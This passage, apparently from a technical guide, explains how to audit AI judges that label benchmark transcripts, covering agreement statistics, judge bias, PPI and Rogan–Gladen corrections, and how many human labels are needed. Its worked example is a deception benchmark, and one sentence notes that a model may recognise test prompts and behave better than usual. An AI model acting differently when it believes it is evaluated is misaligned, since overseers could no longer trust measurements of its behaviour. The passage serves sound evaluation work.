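None of these statistics comes with a principled cut-off. Calderon and colleagues point out that nobody has established whether an F1 score of 0.6, for example, is good enough to replace human annotators. Their alternative annotator test avoids this problem by checking whether the judge matches a group of human annotators at least as well as a member of the group does.

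At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items. The test leaves out one person and compares both that person's labels and the judge's with everyone else's. On each item, whichever of the two agrees better with the others gets a point, and both get one if they tie. A statistical test then checks whether the judge's share of points is higher than the person's share minus an allowance, ε, which reflects the extra cost of human labels. This is repeated for each person, with a correction for running several tests, and the judge passes overall if it passes this check against at least half of the people.

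Calderon and colleagues found that commercial models passed the test on eight of ten datasets. The test improves on an arbitrary kappa threshold because it accounts for human disagreement and makes the trade-off between cost and quality explicit. If people often disagree, the judge doesn't have to match a majority label that many of them would reject.

When a behaviour is rare, ties can let a judge pass the test without ever detecting it. Suppose three experts agree on all of 100 transcripts, of which 10 are deceptive, and the judge labels them all honest. The judge ties with each expert on the 90 honest transcripts and loses on the 10 deceptive ones, so it gets 90% of the possible points and each expert gets 100%. With an allowance of 0.2, the value recommended for expert annotators, the judge must score significantly above 80%, so it passes against all three experts. Calderon and colleagues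 offer a modified test for unbalanced labels, which an alignment benchmark would usually need. The modified test still doesn't measure the judge's bias.

### How much bias a given level of agreement allows

Every disagreement on a yes-or-no label is either a false alarm, which raises the judge's rate, or a miss, which lowers it. If both are shares of all the items, then:

$$1 - \text{agreement} = \text{false alarms} + \text{misses}$$

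$$\text{judge bias} = \text{false alarms} - \text{misses}$$

Percent agreement shows how many errors the judge makes in total, but not how they split between false positives and false negatives. The difference between the two is the bias in the judge's estimated rate. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, use this to prove that an agreement of *r* is compatible with a bias of 1 − *r* in either direction. With 93.5% agreement and a true rate of 10%, the judge's labels could give any rate from 3.5% to 16.5%.

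A judge can't miss more cases of a behaviour than there are, which limits how far it can understate the rate of a rare one. If 1% of transcripts are deceptive, the judge can understate the deception rate by at most 1 percentage point. It can still overstate the rate by the full 1 − *r* if there are enough honest transcripts to flag by mistake. With 95% agreement, a benchmark could therefore report 6% deception for a model that deceives 1% of the time.

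Rankings are even more vulnerable to this bias, because it can run in opposite directions for two models. Suppose one model deceives in 20% of transcripts and another in 10%, and the judge agrees with people 93.5% of the time on each. If all the judge's errors are missed cases for the first model and false alarms for the second, it will report rates of 13.5% and 16.5%, which reverses the order. On its own, an agreement rate of *r* guarantees the right order only when the true rates differ by more than 2(1 − *r*), or 13 points here. Leading models often differ by a few points, so Dorner and colleagues conclude that agreement would have to exceed 99% on every model tested.

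These are worst cases, but one of them has a plausible cause. Suppose a judge supplies the answer key for 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 84 right. One tested model gets the same 84 right plus 4 more, for a true score of 88, and a better one gets the same 84 right plus 10 more, for 94. The judge marks each extra correct answer as wrong because it differs from the judge's own, and marks the models' remaining errors as right because the judge made them too. It therefore gives the weaker model 96 and the stronger one 90. In both cases 84% of its marks are correct, so its measured agreement would not reveal the reversal. Dorner and colleagues prove that this happens whenever a judge grades yes-or-no answers from models that get right everything it gets right, plus more. Real models' correct answers don't overlap this neatly. When they used Llama 3 70B's answers, 79% of which were right, as the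 key for ten leading models of 2024 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the ranking changed a great deal but didn't fully reverse.

High agreement doesn't guarantee that the judge's labels will save human work either. Suppose 3.4% of transcripts are deceptive and a judge flags 3.4% of them at random. On average it agrees with people 93.4% of the time and has no bias. But its labels have no correlation with the human ones, so they can't help estimate the deception rate, because the squared correlation determines how many human labels a judge can save. Kappa would reveal this problem, since it would be 0. Dorner and colleagues prove that such a case exists for any agreement rate from 50% up to, but not including, 100%. The judge's lack of bias doesn't help, because the team can't know about it without collecting human labels.

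### When high agreement goes with false findings

Researchers often compare two models or two versions of a prompt by running a significance test on a judge's scores. At the usual 5% level, the test should report a difference in only 5% of cases where none exists. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated comparisons between groups with no true difference to see how often biased judges would cause the test to report a difference. The simulations come with evalstats, a software package for analysing AI evaluations.

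On five-point rating scales, false positives were most common when agreement was about 0.80 to 0.90 on most measures, including weighted kappa, and they returned to the expected 5% only above 0.99. On seven-point scales, they were most common at 0.92 to 0.95. With yes-or-no labels, a higher kappa did mean fewer false positives, but the false-positive rate was still about 37% at a kappa of 0.81. Percent agreement and AC1 were no safer, because when the bias was large, the same value of either measure could occur with a small risk of a false positive or with near certainty of one.

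A judge that agrees more with people can still produce more false findings if its errors come from bias, such as consistently favouring one group, rather than from random noise that averages out. A significance test divides the difference between the groups by its standard error. Bias increases that difference, whereas noise increases the standard error and so makes a significant result less likely.

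For example, suppose a judge over-rates one of two groups by 0.3 standard deviations, with 200 items in each group. If its random errors are small and its scores correlate at 0.96 with human scores within each group, a standard test will find a false difference about 82% of the time. If its random errors are large and the correlation is 0.45, the test will find one about 27% of the time. The second judge is less accurate, but its larger random errors make the bias harder to detect.

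With yes-or-no labels, a larger bias requires more disagreements, so a higher kappa offers some protection. But in large samples, even a small bias can be statistically significant. Suppose two models both deceive in 10% of transcripts, and the judge catches 80% of the deception in each. It correctly labels 95% of the first model's honest transcripts and 97% of the second's, perhaps because the second writes more plainly. Its kappa is 0.675 for the first model and 0.75 for the second, both "substantial". It reports deception rates of 12.5% and 10.7%. With 5,000 transcripts per model, the difference has a *p*-value of about 0.005, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in 200 studies.

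The high false positive rates in the simulations depend on the judge treating the groups differently. A bias that shifts every group's score equally cancels out when the groups are compared, and judges with no bias produced false positives about 5% of the time at every level of agreement. The peak at high agreement also depends on holding the bias fixed while reducing the noise. If better judges have less of both, their false positive rate may fall as agreement rises. Across all of Arawjo's main simulations with rating scales and continuous scores, uncorrected tests gave false positives about 15% of the time, three times the expected rate but far below the peaks. The simulations show that high agreement doesn't rule out favouritism and can make it easier to mistake for a real effect, but they don't show that high agreement is itself a warning sign.

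Arawjo also gives an example with real judges and human ratings. Six language models scored 860 student essays on four topics, and the analysis used their average scores. On a random sample of 30 essays per topic, these averages had a weighted kappa of 0.66 with trained raters' scores. The judges' scores differed significantly between topics (*p* = 0.0002), including in three of the six pairwise comparisons. But the trained raters had scored all 860 essays, and their scores didn't differ significantly between topics (*p* = 0.47). The judges had overrated essays on one topic by 0.15 points on a five-point scale and underrated those on another by 0.06. This bias remained despite the use of judges from six different companies, random sampling and blind human rating.

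The same problem can hide a real improvement. In a synthetic example, Arawjo used a judge biased toward long answers to test a prompt that made answers shorter and better. The judge's scores showed no difference between the old and new prompts, although the new one was actually better by 1.5 points out of 25. The intraclass correlation between the judge's scores and the human scores, which measures absolute agreement, was still 0.83. In an alignment benchmark, a judge with a similar bias could miss a fall in sycophancy if the less sycophantic model also wrote shorter answers.

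### Which figures to report

The table of four counts is the most useful thing to publish, because readers can compute everything else from it. The figures below are for the worked example, with 95% intervals.

| Figure | Value | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Judge bias | +2.5 points (−1.0 to 6.0) | Adjusting the published rate, or stating how wrong it may be |
| Sensitivity | 0.80 (0.58 to 0.92) | Predicting missed cases at another base rate, if the judge behaves the same way there |
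| Specificity | 0.95 (0.91 to 0.97) | Predicting false alarms, under the same condition |
| Kappa | 0.675 (0.50 to 0.85) | Concluding that the labels beat chance, and comparing judges on the same items |
| Percent agreement | 93.5% (90% to 97%) | Limiting the bias on the audited items to 6.5 points in either direction |

These figures don't justify publishing the judge's 12.5% as if people had produced it. The interval for the bias includes 6 points, and a bias that large would mean that nearly half of the reported deception is false. The interval also includes zero, so a team could report that it found no significant bias, but that would leave out the possibility of a large one.

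The readers' agreement with one another should be reported alongside these figures. A kappa of 0.675 would be disappointing if two readers reached 0.95 on the same transcripts, but about as good as anyone could expect if they reached 0.70.

A reader can sometimes recover the four counts when an audit leaves them out. Chance agreement can be calculated from percent agreement and kappa as (*p*ₒ − κ) / (1 − κ), which is 80% in the worked example. It depends only on the two labellers' rates. If the audit also states that the judge flagged 12.5% of the audited items, the human rate must have been 10%. Rounding makes the result approximate, and the method fails if the judge flagged exactly half of the items, as in an audit of 100 flagged and 100 cleared transcripts.

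To compare models, the team needs these figures for each model separately, as Arawjo's reporting checklist recommends for every condition in a study. A pooled kappa can't show that the judge is stricter with one model than with another. Auditing a comparison therefore requires people to read more transcripts. If the 200 transcripts came equally from ten models, each with a deception rate of 10%, people would read about two deceptive transcripts per model, far too few to show whether the judge treats the models alike.

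## Correcting the benchmark score with the audited labels

A team can use the audited labels both to describe the judge's errors and to remove their average effect from the published score. In the worked example, the judge flags 12.5% of the transcripts as deceptive, while people would flag 10%. The team can correct the 12.5% to 10% by either inverting the judge's error rates or subtracting its average error. The two methods agree exactly only because the example's audit sample has the same proportions as the full set. In a real audit, they would give somewhat different answers, with different margins of error.

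### Inverting the error rates

The older method comes from epidemiology. In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen showed how to estimate the prevalence of a disease from a screening test that makes mistakes, and Lee and colleagues apply their formula to AI judges. It starts from the identity that the reported rate is the deception the judge catches plus the honest behaviour it flags by mistake. Collecting the terms that contain the base rate gives:

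$$\text{reported rate} = (\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1) \times \text{base rate} + (1 - \text{specificity})$$

Solving for the base rate gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate:

$$\text{base rate} = \frac{\text{reported rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1} = \frac{0.125 + 0.95 - 1}{0.80 + 0.95 - 1} = 0.10$$

The numerator subtracts the 5% of transcripts that the judge would flag even if none were deceptive. The denominator is Youden's J, which is 0.75 here. Each additional percentage point of deceptive transcripts raises the judge's flag rate by only 0.75 points, so the formula divides by 0.75 to correct for this.

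Dividing by J also magnifies estimation errors. If J were 0.2, a one-point error in the estimated false-alarm rate would move the corrected score by 4.5 points at a base rate of 10%. The formula can also produce impossible values. If the judge in the example flagged only 4% of a well-behaved model's transcripts, which is below its false-alarm rate, the corrected deception rate would be −1.3%. Lee and colleagues set such negative values to zero.

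The variance (the square of the standard error) has one term for each estimated quantity:

$$\text{Var} \approx \frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{N} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{n_0} + \theta^2\,\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{n_1}\right]$$

Here *p* is the judge's rate on the *N* = 4,800 transcripts that nobody audited, θ is the base rate, *q*₀ and *q*₁ are specificity and sensitivity, and *n*₀ and *n*₁ are the 180 honest and 20 deceptive transcripts in the audit. The standard error is 2.4 points. About two thirds of the variance comes from the specificity term, even though the audit measures specificity more precisely than sensitivity, because most transcripts are honest and a small error in the false-alarm rate affects all the honest ones.

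The approximation is poor when counts are small, so Lee and colleagues add one success and one failure to the counts behind each error rate before computing the interval. In the worked example, the interval runs from 5.2% to 15.2%. The 200 human labels alone gave a narrower interval, from 5.8% to 14.2%, so the team would have had a more precise estimate without the judge.

### Subtracting the average error

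Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't need the two error rates. It needs only the average difference between the judge's label and the human one. In the audit the judge raised 9 false alarms and missed 4 deceptive transcripts, so it overcounted by 5 in 200, and PPI subtracts that from the judge's rate:

$$0.125 - \frac{9 - 4}{200} = 0.10$$

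If people audit a random sample of the transcripts, this estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is. The judge's average label has the same expected value on the audited transcripts as on the others, so the two averages cancel, leaving only the expected value of the human labels. A bad judge only makes the estimate less precise. The idea predates language models by decades. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) point out in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* that survey statisticians know the same formula as the difference estimator.

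The standard error is easy to calculate by hand. Each audited transcript scores +1 for a false alarm, −1 for a miss and 0 for agreement. These scores have a variance of 13/200 − 0.025², or about 0.064, and dividing by 200 gives the variance of their average. Adding the small variance of the judge's rate on the other 4,800 transcripts and taking the square root gives a standard error of 1.9 points, compared with 2.1 for the human labels alone.

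### PPI++ and the weight on the judge

The two corrections look unrelated, but when a team takes everything from a single audit, both have the same form:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{human rate in the audit} + \lambda \times (\text{judge's rate elsewhere} - \text{judge's rate in the audit})$$

Suppose the audit results matched the worked example, with the judge flagging 12.5% of the audited transcripts, but the judge flagged 14% of the other 4,800. The audit sample then probably contained a little less deception than the full set, so the team should raise its estimate above 10%. The size of the increase depends on the weight λ, which is always 1 in plain PPI, 1/J (1.33 here) in Rogan–Gladen, and 0 if the team ignores the judge.

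PPI++ chooses the weight that makes the variance smallest:

$$\lambda = \frac{\text{Cov}(\text{human}, \text{judge})}{(1 + n/N)\,\text{Var}(\text{judge})} = \frac{0.0675}{1.042 \times 0.1094} \approx 0.59$$

The covariance measures how much the two labels vary together, and *n* is the 200 audited transcripts. In the table of counts, people called 16 of the 25 flagged transcripts deceptive (64%) and 4 of the 175 cleared ones (2.3%). Each additional flag therefore corresponds to about 0.62 more deceptive transcripts, whereas plain PPI counts it as one. The weight is slightly lower than 0.62 because the judge's flag rate on the other 4,800 transcripts also has some sampling error.

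| Method | Weight | Estimate if the judge flags 14% elsewhere | Standard error, base rate 10% | Standard error, base rate 2% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Human labels alone | 0 | 10.0% | 2.1 points | 1.0 points |
| PPI++ | 0.59 | 10.9% | 1.6 points | 0.9 points |
| Plain PPI | 1 | 11.5% | 1.9 points | 1.6 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.33 | 12.0% | 2.4 points | 2.2 points |

(At a base rate of 2%, the best weight for PPI++ falls to 0.23.)

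Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) get nearly the same estimate with a different method in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. Their efficient estimator replaces each judge label with the share of audited transcripts with the same label that people called deceptive. In the worked example, the 625 flagged transcripts count as 0.64 each, or 400 in total, and the 4,375 cleared ones count as 4/175 each, or 100. The sum is 500 of 5,000, or 10%. They prove that in large samples no other well-behaved estimator has a smaller variance, and that PPI++ with the best weight matches it for yes-or-no labels. They also prove that plain PPI always has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect.

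### When a correction is worse than ignoring the judge

A correction uses the judge's labels on the audited transcripts, which vary by chance just as the human labels do. If the two sets of labels are correlated strongly enough, their chance variation partly cancels. Otherwise, the correction adds more noise than it removes.

Song and colleagues show that, with a small audit, plain PPI beats the human labels alone only if the variance of the judge's labels is less than twice their covariance with the human labels. The judge in the example meets this condition, with a variance of 0.109 and twice the covariance equal to 0.135. At a base rate of 2%, it fails badly, with values of 0.061 and 0.029, because most of its flags are then false alarms unrelated to the human labels. For this judge, plain PPI is worse than the human labels alone whenever fewer than about 7% of transcripts are deceptive,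 and a developer would hope its model falls in that range.

Rogan–Gladen has a stricter requirement. With unlimited judge labels, it beats human labels alone only if the squared correlation between the judge's labels and the human labels is above one half, and in the worked example it is 0.46. Even a judge that is right 95% of the time on both deceptive and honest transcripts meets this requirement only when the base rate of deception is between about 6% and 94%. Lee and colleagues checked seven judges against human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous models' answers, and none met it, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini did meet it.

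PPI++ avoids the problem in large samples, because the weight can shrink towards zero when the judge's labels are uninformative. But the team has to estimate the weight from the same scarce human labels, which adds error. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed in *No Free Lunch* that, if the human's and judge's labels both follow a normal distribution, PPI++ beats the human labels alone only when the correlation between the two sets exceeds 1/√(*n* − 2), where *n* is the number of human labels. This threshold is 0.24 for 20 human labels and 0.07 for 200, so most judges would exceed it with an audit of reasonable size.

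The correction helps less with yes-or-no labels for a rare behaviour. Mani and colleagues also derive an exact variance for a version of PPI++ that splits the audit in half, uses one half to set the weight and the other to compute the estimate, then swaps the halves and averages the two results. Applied to the example's judge at a base rate of 2%, with 200 human labels and unlimited judge labels, their formula gives a standard error of 0.97 points, against 0.99 for the human labels alone. With 100 human labels it gives 1.46 against 1.40, so the correction makes the estimate slightly worse. At a base rate of 10% and with 200 human labels, estimating the weight adds only about a tenth of a point to the standard error.

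Teams usually set the weight and compute the standard error from the same labels. The PPI++ interval then always comes out narrower than the human-only one, even if the estimate is less precise. Mani and colleagues tested this on predictions from AlphaFold, a protein-structure model, that had a correlation of 0.81 with the true labels. With 20 true labels, only 87% of the intervals contained the right answer. Splitting the audit in half largely fixed this.

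A similar error arises if a team uses the same 200 labels to improve the judge's prompt and then to correct the judge's score. The judge will make fewer mistakes on those 200 transcripts than on the rest, so the correction will be too small. Song and colleagues call this double-dipping, and in their tests on housing-price data it produced intervals that were too narrow. The labels for improving the judge should come from different transcripts.

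Results on real preference votes show how little a weak judge may contribute. Chen and colleagues took Arena votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with each of three other models, treated a random 10% of the votes as the audit, and used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. Over 1,000 random splits, 90% intervals for the win rate had the following average widths:

| Method | Average width of 90% interval |
|---|---:|
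| PPI++ and the efficient estimator | 27 to 30 points |
| Plain PPI | 35 to 44 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 76 to 96 points |

The uncorrected judge did even worse. Its intervals never contained the true win rate in three of the six combinations of judge and opponent, so correction was necessary. But the comparison doesn't include estimates from the human labels alone. Each audit had 41 to 49 votes, which would give an interval about 23 to 26 points wide by the ordinary formula. On these data, the team would probably have done as well using only the human votes. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) similarly found only marginal gains from PPI++ on 5,360 pairwise comparisons, because the model's preferences correlated only weakly with people's. The paper's own method did better by using a logistic regression to select comparisons on which the model and people were likely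 to agree.

### When the audit has a different base rate

Lee and colleagues recommend Rogan–Gladen, even though Chen and colleagues' proof seems to count against it. They acknowledge that it can have the higher variance, but they prefer it because audits are expensive, so a team may reuse one set of labeled transcripts for months while the amount of deception in new test data changes.

Suppose a team audited the worked example's judge on a test set in which 40% of transcripts were deceptive, where it flagged 35% and so understated deception by 5 points. The team now runs it on a new set with a true rate of 10%, and it flags 12.5%. Rogan–Gladen uses only the error rates and gives 10%. Plain PPI adds back the 5 points and gives 17.5%. PPI++ gives about 23%, because it leans even more on the human rate in the old audit. In general, the error from a change of base rate is:

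$$(1 - \lambda J) \times (\text{base rate in the audit} - \text{base rate in the test data})$$

Rogan–Gladen sets λ to 1/J, so the error disappears. The methods with smaller weights are more precise when the audit is a random sample, but they are more biased here. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation that held the true accuracy of the test data at 50% and varied the audit data's true accuracy from 25% to 75%. Of the five estimators they compared, only Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased.

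Its protection depends on the judge having the same sensitivity and specificity on both sets. Lee and colleagues justify this by noting that the judge and its prompt don't change, but the judge's error rates can also change with the transcripts. The subtler model described earlier still deceives in 10% of transcripts, but the judge flags only 9.5%. Rogan–Gladen with the old error rates then gives (0.095 − 0.05)/0.75, or 6%, which is four percentage points too low, while the raw score was only half a point too low. PPI with a random audit of the new transcripts would be right on average.

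The two papers therefore disagree less than they seem to. Chen and colleagues assume that people read a random subset of the transcripts being scored, and leave changes of base rate to future work. Lee and colleagues allow the base rate to change but assume that the error rates don't. The first assumption is much easier to defend, since a team can make it true by drawing the audit at random (or with known unequal chances, which the formulas can take into account). A team can't guarantee that the error rates have stayed the same, and they may well have changed. Transcripts collected to test a judge are likely to contain a lot of deception, much of it unusually obvious, so the base rate and the sensitivity would both be too high.

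PPI++ with a fresh random audit is therefore the better default for a published rate. Rogan–Gladen is useful when nobody can label the new transcripts, but the team should then state that the result depends on error rates measured on other data.

### Sharing one audit between models

Reusing one model's audit for other models saves the most human work when a benchmark covers many models, but it can leave them ranked in the wrong order. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that if two models share the same estimated error rates, the Rogan–Gladen difference between them is the difference between their raw scores divided by J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1). The correction can therefore widen the difference, but it can't reverse it when the raw scores rank the wrong model higher. PPI++ has the same problem, because making it unbiased with an audit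 of a different model requires a weight of 1/J, which turns it into Rogan–Gladen.

Fiedler tested this by comparing Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, where the correct answers are known. The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points, with 95% intervals, when Mistral Large was the judge.

| | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---:|---:|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
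| Raw judge scores | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared audit | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate audits | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate audits | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind Qwen, with an interval far from zero. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so the judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Separate Rogan–Gladen corrections avoided a confident mistake only because their interval was more than 100 points wide. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated the gap by 10 points, and its interval excluded the true value.

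Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference between the two, before trusting a shared correction. These checks would have caught the problem in the biology case but not in the mathematics case, where the values of J were 0.40 and 0.52 and the interval for their difference included zero. Finding no difference in a small audit is weak evidence that there is none, and in mathematics the shared correction still turned a near-tie into an apparent 9-point lead for Qwen.

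In simulations with a true gap of 5 points, PPI++ with separate audits stayed close to its intended 95% coverage across the full range of judge quality. The extra human labels seem worth paying for in comparisons between models.

### Limiting the judge's possible error rates

A team may have good reason to believe that its judge's error rates lie within certain limits. If it knew both rates exactly in the worked example, its estimate would rely mostly on the 4,800 judge labels, and the standard error would fall from 1.6 points to about 0.6. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) try to achieve some of this reduction without assuming exact values.

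Shen and colleagues' method, constrained maximum likelihood, finds the base rate, sensitivity and false-alarm rate that together make the observed counts most probable. These counts are the four cells of the audit table and the numbers of flagged and cleared transcripts outside the audit. Without constraints, the method has the same large-sample variance as PPI++. Shen and colleagues add limits on sensitivity and the false-alarm rate, which they calculate from the audit as 75% credible intervals (ranges that contain the true value with 75% probability, if every value is assumed equally likely beforehand). For the worked example, the limits would be about 0.67 to 0.87 for sensitivity and 3.6% to 7.5% for false alarms. The limits narrow as the audit grows.

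On SafeRLHF, a dataset for measuring unsafe responses, the constraints reduced the mean squared error (variance plus squared bias) by about 9% compared with the best existing methods. Results on a dataset of toxic comments were similar. When human labels were scarce, applying the method separately to responses grouped by the judge's confidence reduced the error on SafeRLHF by more than 30%. Some of that larger gain comes from the grouping, which other methods can use too.

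The limits bias the estimate whenever they exclude the true error rates, and more judge labels won't remove that bias. For a rare behaviour, the false-alarm rate matters most. In the worked example, setting it one percentage point too low would raise the estimated deception rate by about 1.1 points, while setting sensitivity one point too low would raise it by only about 0.1. Shen and colleagues' theory covers error rates fixed in advance, but the full method takes its limits from the same human labels that enter the estimate, so the evidence for it is experimental. It looks most useful for a quick internal estimate from a few dozen labels. An unbiased method is easier to defend for a published rate.

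### Scores and rankings

PPI works the same way for numerical scores. If a judge gives transcripts an average sycophancy score of 4.2 out of 10, and its scores in the audit average 0.6 higher than people's, the corrected average is 3.6. Correcting the average gives little information about how many transcripts score above a threshold. When the headline figure is the share of transcripts scoring 7 or more, as in Bloom, the team should therefore first convert both the judge's and the human scores to "7 or more" or "below 7" and then correct the share.

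With numerical scores, PPI++ is no longer always the most precise method, because its single weight assumes a linear relation between the judge's scores and human scores. Chen and colleagues simulated a judge with a three-point scale whose top category covered anything from slightly to vastly better than the middle one. All the corrected intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. The narrowest intervals came from replacing each judge score with the average human score for that category, as the efficient estimator does, or from fitting a smooth curve.

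A metric can also combine several labels. In *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, Divekar (2026) measured the share of relevant products among the top four results of a shopping search. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's labels on 60,000 queries to 30 human-labelled ones reduced the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50. Using only 3,000 Claude-labelled queries gave nearly the same result, because the human labels were already the main source of uncertainty.

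Pairwise comparisons fit the same formulas if the label is "people preferred the first answer". *AutoEval Done Right* (2025) applies PPI to votes from Chatbot Arena in this way. But a ranking website usually chooses which pairs of models to show based on earlier votes, for example by showing more comparisons between the current leaders. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by weighting each vote by one over the probability that the site would choose that pair. It also gives the judge's predictions a weight tuned to reduce the variance.

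They tested the method on ten models, with 10,000 simulated votes and judge predictions for another 30,000 prompts. A reward model, which scores answers automatically, stood in for the human voters. When the simulated site concentrated on the leading models, ordinary PPI++ produced 90% intervals that never contained the true difference in strength for at least one pair of models. The new method's intervals contained the true difference at least 88% of the time for every pair. Adding the judge's predictions to the votes reduced the mean squared error by 36%. Even so, the method recovered the exact order of the ten models in only 36% of trials, up from 29%.

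### Errors that no correction repairs

Every method here treats the human labels as correct. In the earlier example, the readers report a rate of 14% when the true rate is 10%. Adding the judge's labels with PPI++ would still centre the estimate on 14%, but with a narrower interval than the human labels alone would give, so the team would be more confident in the wrong rate.

Gaps in the audit cause a similar problem. If readers skip hard-to-follow transcripts, and those contain more deception than the rest, the completed labels no longer represent the full set. Song and colleagues show that when an item's chance of being labeled depends on what its label would be, every method they tested is biased, including the plain average of the human labels. A team should therefore finish its random sample, including the tedious transcripts, and report how many it couldn't label.

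The corrected rate also describes only the transcripts in the benchmark. If researchers wrote the 5,000 prompts to tempt the model into deceiving, the rate in ordinary use could be far below 10%. It could also be higher, if the model recognises the prompts as a test and behaves better than usual. Even human labels on all 5,000 transcripts can't show which is true.

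## Working out how many human labels are needed

With a PPI++ correction, the 200 human labels and 5,000 judge labels in the worked example give an estimated deception rate of 10%, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. Whether that is precise enough depends on the decision the estimate will be used for.

Suppose a developer will release the model only if the whole 95% interval lies below 15%. If the true rate is 10%, an audit of this size will clear the model about nine times in ten. If the limit is 13% instead, the same audit will clear it slightly less than half the time, even though the true rate is still 10%. To have an 80% chance of clearing the model, the audit needs a margin of error about 0.7 times the gap between the expected rate and the limit, so a gap of 3 points requires a margin of about 2 points.

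A team that ignored the judge would need the following number of human labels for a margin of *m*, where θ is the base rate:

$$n^* = \frac{1.96^2\,\theta(1-\theta)}{m^2}$$

For a base rate of 10% and a margin of 2 points, *n*\* is 865. The team doesn't know the base rate beforehand, so it has to guess it or estimate it from a small pilot. The most cautious guess is 50%, which gives 2,401 labels.

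### How many labels the judge can save

Part of the variation in human labels is predictable from the judge's labels, and the squared correlation ρ² is the size of that part. It is 0.46 in the worked example. The team can average the predictable part over all *N* transcripts, since each has a judge label, but it can average the rest only over the *n* transcripts that people read. The variance of the corrected rate is therefore

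$$\theta(1-\theta)\left[\frac{\rho^2}{N} + \frac{1-\rho^2}{n}\right]$$

The effective sample size is the number of human labels that would give the same variance without a judge:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 - \rho^2(1 - n/N)}$$

Arawjo recommends this formula for planning an audit, and Kim derives an equivalent one from missing-data statistics. If humans label 200 of 5,000 transcripts, the formula gives the equivalent of 360 human labels, so the judge's labels are as useful as about 160 more human labels.

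To plan an audit, the team sets the effective sample size to *n*\* and solves for *n*:

$$n = \frac{n^*(1-\rho^2)}{1 - n^*\rho^2/N}$$

As *N* grows, the denominator approaches 1, and *n* falls towards *n*\*(1 − ρ²). More judge labels can't bring *n* below this limit, because they don't help with the part of the human labels that the judge can't predict.

| Margin of error | Human labels alone | With 5,000 judge labels | With unlimited judge labels |
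|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ±4 points | 217 | 119 | 117 |
| ±2 points | 865 | 505 | 465 |
| ±1 point | 3,458 | 2,732 | 1,858 |

For a margin of 2 points, having the judge label 50,000 transcripts instead of 5,000 would reduce the number of human labels needed only from 505 to 469. For a margin of 1 point, more judge labels would help a lot, because people would otherwise have to read more than half of the 5,000 transcripts.

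These figures treat the 5,000 transcripts as a sample of what the model would do on similar prompts. If the team only wants the rate on those 5,000 transcripts, it needs about 425 human labels for a margin of 2 points.

Kim's main example has a better judge, with a ρ² of 0.70, and a target equivalent to 200 human labels. With 2,000 judged items, people need to label only 65. With 400 judged items, the formula gives a minimum of 93 human labels, so a budget of 100 is enough. Judging more items saves far fewer human labels when the judge is weak. For a target equivalent to 100 human labels, going from 200 judged items to 400 lowers the number people need to label from 33 to 25 if ρ² is 0.8, but only from 95 to 92 if it is 0.1.

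Costs rarely change the plan much. If a human label costs $5 and a judge label costs 2 cents, the 505 human labels and 5,000 judge labels cost about $2,625. The cheapest combination with the same precision, about 492 human labels and 7,200 judge labels, would save roughly $20, minus the cost of generating the extra transcripts.

### Planning with an uncertain correlation

The team has to estimate ρ² for the formula before the audit can measure it. Kim warns that a small or unrepresentative pilot can overstate ρ², which leaves the team with too few human labels. If a team planned Kim's audit of 65 labels and 2,000 items for a ρ² of 0.70, but the true value was 0.46, the effective sample size would be 118 instead of 200, and the margin of error would be 30% wider.

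Pilot estimates are imprecise enough to allow this mistake. In the worked example, the correlation is almost the same as kappa, which had an interval of 0.50 to 0.85. Squaring those limits gives a rough range for ρ² of 0.25 to 0.72. Even after a pilot of 200, the team would need 678 human labels for a margin of 2 points if ρ² is 0.25, and 277 if it is 0.72. Kim suggests planning with a deliberately low value or checking a range of values. A team that plans for the low value can report a narrower interval if the correlation turns out to be higher.

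### Why a judge rarely does better than halving the work

Dorner and colleagues prove that, on a test with right and wrong answers, ρ² can't exceed one half if the judge is no more accurate than the tested model. The judge's labels can then at most double the effective sample size. A more sophisticated correction based on the same yes-or-no labels wouldn't raise this limit, because PPI++ with the best weight is already as precise as an unbiased method can be.

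In a deception benchmark, the tested model's "accuracy" is the share of transcripts in which it is honest. The limit therefore applies when the judge's error rate is at least as high as the deception rate. This depends little on which model is more capable, so a weak but honest model can be just as hard to audit with few human labels as a strong one.

Dorner and colleagues' full proof uses calculus to find the largest possible correlation. A shorter argument, similar to the one they use for judges that give probabilities, has four steps:

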